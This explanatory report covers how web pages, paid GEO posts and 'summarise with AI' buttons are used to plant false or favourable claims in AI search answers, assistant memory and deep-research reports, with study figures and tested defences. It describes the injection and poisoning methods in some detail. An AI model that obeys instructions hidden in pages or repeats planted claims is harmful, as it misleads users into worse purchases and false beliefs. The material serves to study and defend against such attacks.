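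In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and several Chinese products. They posted 27 articles on public websites and asked the services about the articles daily for a week.

| Subject of the articles | Services that cited them | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated their distinctive details |
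|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on a much-discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns count answers from the day a service first cited an article. No earlier page mentioned the invented product or the invented concept, but the product did worse, perhaps because shopping questions also bring up pages about real competitors. The subjects also differed in other ways, so the number of existing pages may not fully explain the differences in results.

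### The hot dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too. Anthropic's Claude did not, though it may only have been slower to find the page.

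In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and OpenAI had told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo checked later, Google's overview said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of other reporters and, when pressed, said Germain's claim came from a misleading or humorous source.

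It is unclear whether Google fixed the general weakness or only the famous answer. Germain had also invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's overview still described them when his interviewer searched for them during the interview.

Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, tried to take the title from him with an article about a later contest, but an assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC had said it was false.

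Germain's success may also have depended on his website, since a journalist's established site probably ranks better in searches than an unknown blog. Liu and colleagues put 40 posts on a blog they hosted themselves, and none of the ten services cited it within a week. In the same experiment, a single article on a website the services often cited always appeared in answers before a matching article on a website they rarely or never cited. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all.

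Companies use the same method to sell things. In one of the examples Germain found, which Gizmodo lists, a brand of cannabis gummies got the false claim that its products are "free from side effects" into AI answers. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts came directly from press releases.

### A trade in AI answers

Businesses have long written pages to rank well in search engines, a practice called search engine optimisation. In a 2024 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimisation, or GEO, for the equivalent practice aimed at AI answers. They found that authoritative language, quotations, statistics and citations affected whether a source appeared in generated answers. The same year, Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that the wording of a product page could make a language model more likely to recommend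 the product.

The early research mostly measured how visible a page became, not whether anyone ended up with a worse product. It also tended to start from a fixed set of search results, so it didn't test how hard it is to get an assistant to find the page.

GEO companies now find the page as part of their service. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO company $14 to promote a made-up scientific technique. Within 28 minutes, it had published 13 posts on five websites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao was citing one of the posts and repeating its false details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. The posts cost a little over a dollar each, compared with about $19 for the fake Amazon review described earlier.

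In March 2026 a Chinese television investigation promoted a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026). Investigators spread invented expert reviews, rankings and customer comments across the web. AI services then included the tracker in their recommendations, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) ("The information contest behind an AI recommendation"). The newspaper found that the broadcast had made the business of influencing AI answers better known but had not ended it. Some companies that used to offer this service now offered "source management" instead.

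### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using website buttons to add favourable notes about themselves. The buttons offered to summarise a page with AI, but they also sent the user's assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples in links sent by email. The examples came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses was a security company. Free tools made the buttons easy to add to a website.

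A planted note affects only the people who click, but it can influence the answers they get for months, even on subjects where a single web page would compete with many others. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and said their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its search would also have missed buttons that nobody shared by email.

Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, now filters known patterns of this kind, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what it has stored. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It did not publish a success rate from before or after the changes. Separating instructions from content is difficult here because the request arrives as if the user had typed it. An assistant could instead ask for confirmation before storing anything that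 came with a link, though the user would have to click once more.

### How far the text of a page shifts recommendations

Small, honest changes in wording sometimes have a large effect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products in each category. A shopping agent chose a product 200 times. Another AI model, instructed not to invent features, then rewrote one product's description, and the agent chose another 200 times.

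The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, by 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. An even split would give each product 12.5%, so these are useful gains for a few minutes' work. The change was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of product and model, where the gain was between 9 and 24 points. Luck alone would produce about one significant result in 24, so most of the six are probably real.

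Labels had a more consistent effect. For a product that an agent would normally choose 10% of the time, a "sponsored" label cut the rate to 8–9%, while the shop's "overall pick" label raised it to 20–43%. A seller can write its own product description but needs the shop's agreement to get the "overall pick" label.

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested misleading text by giving AI models 600 shopping requests, each with a list of products and about 3,900 words of source material. They then rewrote one page controlled by a seller to favour a product poorly suited to the shopper, and left everything else unchanged.

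When the seller's page was truthful, the unsuitable product reached the top three recommendations in 3 to 13% of cases, depending on the model. A misleading page raised this to 78 to 91%. It also made the first recommendation break at least one of the shopper's firm requirements in 76 to 91% of cases, up from 17 to 41%. The top three still included one of the best products almost as often as before, so a person who compared all three could avoid much of the harm that would come from letting an agent buy the first one.

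These were medium-sized models that anyone can download. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did only slightly better, putting the unsuitable product in its top three 73% of the time. The leading commercial models might be harder to mislead, since false awards had almost no effect on some of them in the simulated marketplace described earlier. The researchers also gave the model the misleading page every time. If a real assistant found the page in one search out of ten, an 80% effect would change only about 8% of its answers.

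In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) included the search step and studied agents that run many searches and write a long report. Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Running many searches gave limited protection because related questions kept leading to the same few public discussions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

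The researchers simulated the addition of about 13 words to one such page, without changing anything on the real web. The chance that a report mentions the planted name is

P(mention) = P(page found) × P(mention, if found)

This was about 37% (76% × 49%) for an agent called STORM, and 31% and 22% for two others. All three are open research systems. The researchers could not test commercial systems without posting false text where real people would read it.

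Moderators of an online supplements forum said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about medical supplements, and a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports. The forum changed its moderation practices.

### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and the definition now includes attempts to manipulate AI responses. It is still unclear what counts as manipulation, since any company that rewrites a page to attract customers wants to change the answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns which kinds of content AI search engines tend to use and rewrites pages to match. If the new page is clearer and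 keeps the same facts, readers may benefit as well.

Checking whether a page's claims are true isn't enough to separate fair promotion from manipulation. One of the misleading pages that Wen and colleagues tested emphasised a product's popularity and awards without claiming that it met the shopper's requirements. It put the unsuitable product in the top three about as often as pages that made false claims. Emphasising real awards is ordinary advertising, which people have learned to discount. The fault in that case lies largely with the assistant, which treats awards as evidence that a product meets an unrelated requirement, such as long battery life.

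Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company's own list in which the company had ranked itself first. Someone who visits the company's website can see the bias, but someone who reads only the summary may not. A company that publishes such a list under its own name is advertising. If it pays for 13 apparently unrelated accounts to say the same thing, that is harder to defend, because it hides who wrote the text and fakes independent support, much as a seller does with fake reviews. Text that gives orders to the AI is also unacceptable, because it has no value to a human reader.

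Strict rules could hurt honest small businesses. Beijing Youth Daily reports that many GEO customers are small or new brands that cannot afford large advertising campaigns and would otherwise rarely appear in assistants' answers.

### Which defences researchers have measured

Wen and colleagues tried five instructions that a developer could add to an assistant. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the top three.

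| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful page | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Misleading page, no defence | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Ignore orders found in web pages | 77% | 81% | 91% |
| Give reasons and cite the source lines | 65% | 86% | 93% |
| Compare all sources so that none dominates | 68% | 74% | 88% |
| Require clear support and admit uncertainty | 65% | 67% | 88% |
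| Check each claim against the evidence before ranking | 50% | 39% | 73% |

The most effective defense was having the model check claims before ranking products. If a seller's page lists a feature under the cheapest plan but the price list excludes it, the model has to record the conflict before it ranks anything. Even with this check, the unsuitable product got through several times as often as it did with a truthful page.

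Requiring citations helped only one of the three models, and it made the overall ranking worse for all of them. A model can cite the misleading line as easily as a reliable one. Visible citations might still help people who open them, but Germain says people seldom do.

*E-GEO* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from tests with 13,746 shopping requests and Amazon listings. When the researchers added a short instruction to flag questionable content, overt manipulation hurt the seller, and listings optimized for the AI tended towards ordinary prose. Overt manipulation is probably easier to flag than a page that leaves out one important drawback.

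Requiring several independent sources would have stopped Germain, at least until the BBC wrote about him, but not the company that supplied 13 posts for $14, unless the assistant could tell that the posts had one author. Counting sources could also reward copying. Liu and colleagues compared invented subjects and found that the one with 20 articles received 128 citations, while the one with a single article received 24. They suggest limiting how much any one website contributes and giving less weight to new posts on open platforms, but have not tested either idea.

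An assistant could also leave out pages that anyone can edit, though this would not have stopped Germain either, because he used his own site. Zhang and colleagues found that excluding such pages lowered the quality score of one agent's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people read forums. Software that looks for unnatural writing did poorly in their tests because the planted text read more smoothly than genuine comments.

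None of these studies measured the effect of warning users that an answer is based on little evidence. Such a warning would suit the hot dog question, but an honest new restaurant with one web page would get the same warning as an imaginary one. An assistant could instead name the source in the answer, for example "according to his own website", so that readers can judge the source, which they can't do when a summary leaves it out.

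The effect of spam penalties is also unknown. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers in its search engine, which PPC Land (2026) describes as applying existing rules. Google may act against sites that break them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. That threat is serious for a company that depends on visitors from Google, but much less so for someone posting from disposable accounts on other people's websites, where a penalty against the whole site would also punish its honest users. Removing a false page may not correct the answers immediately either. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept four days later.
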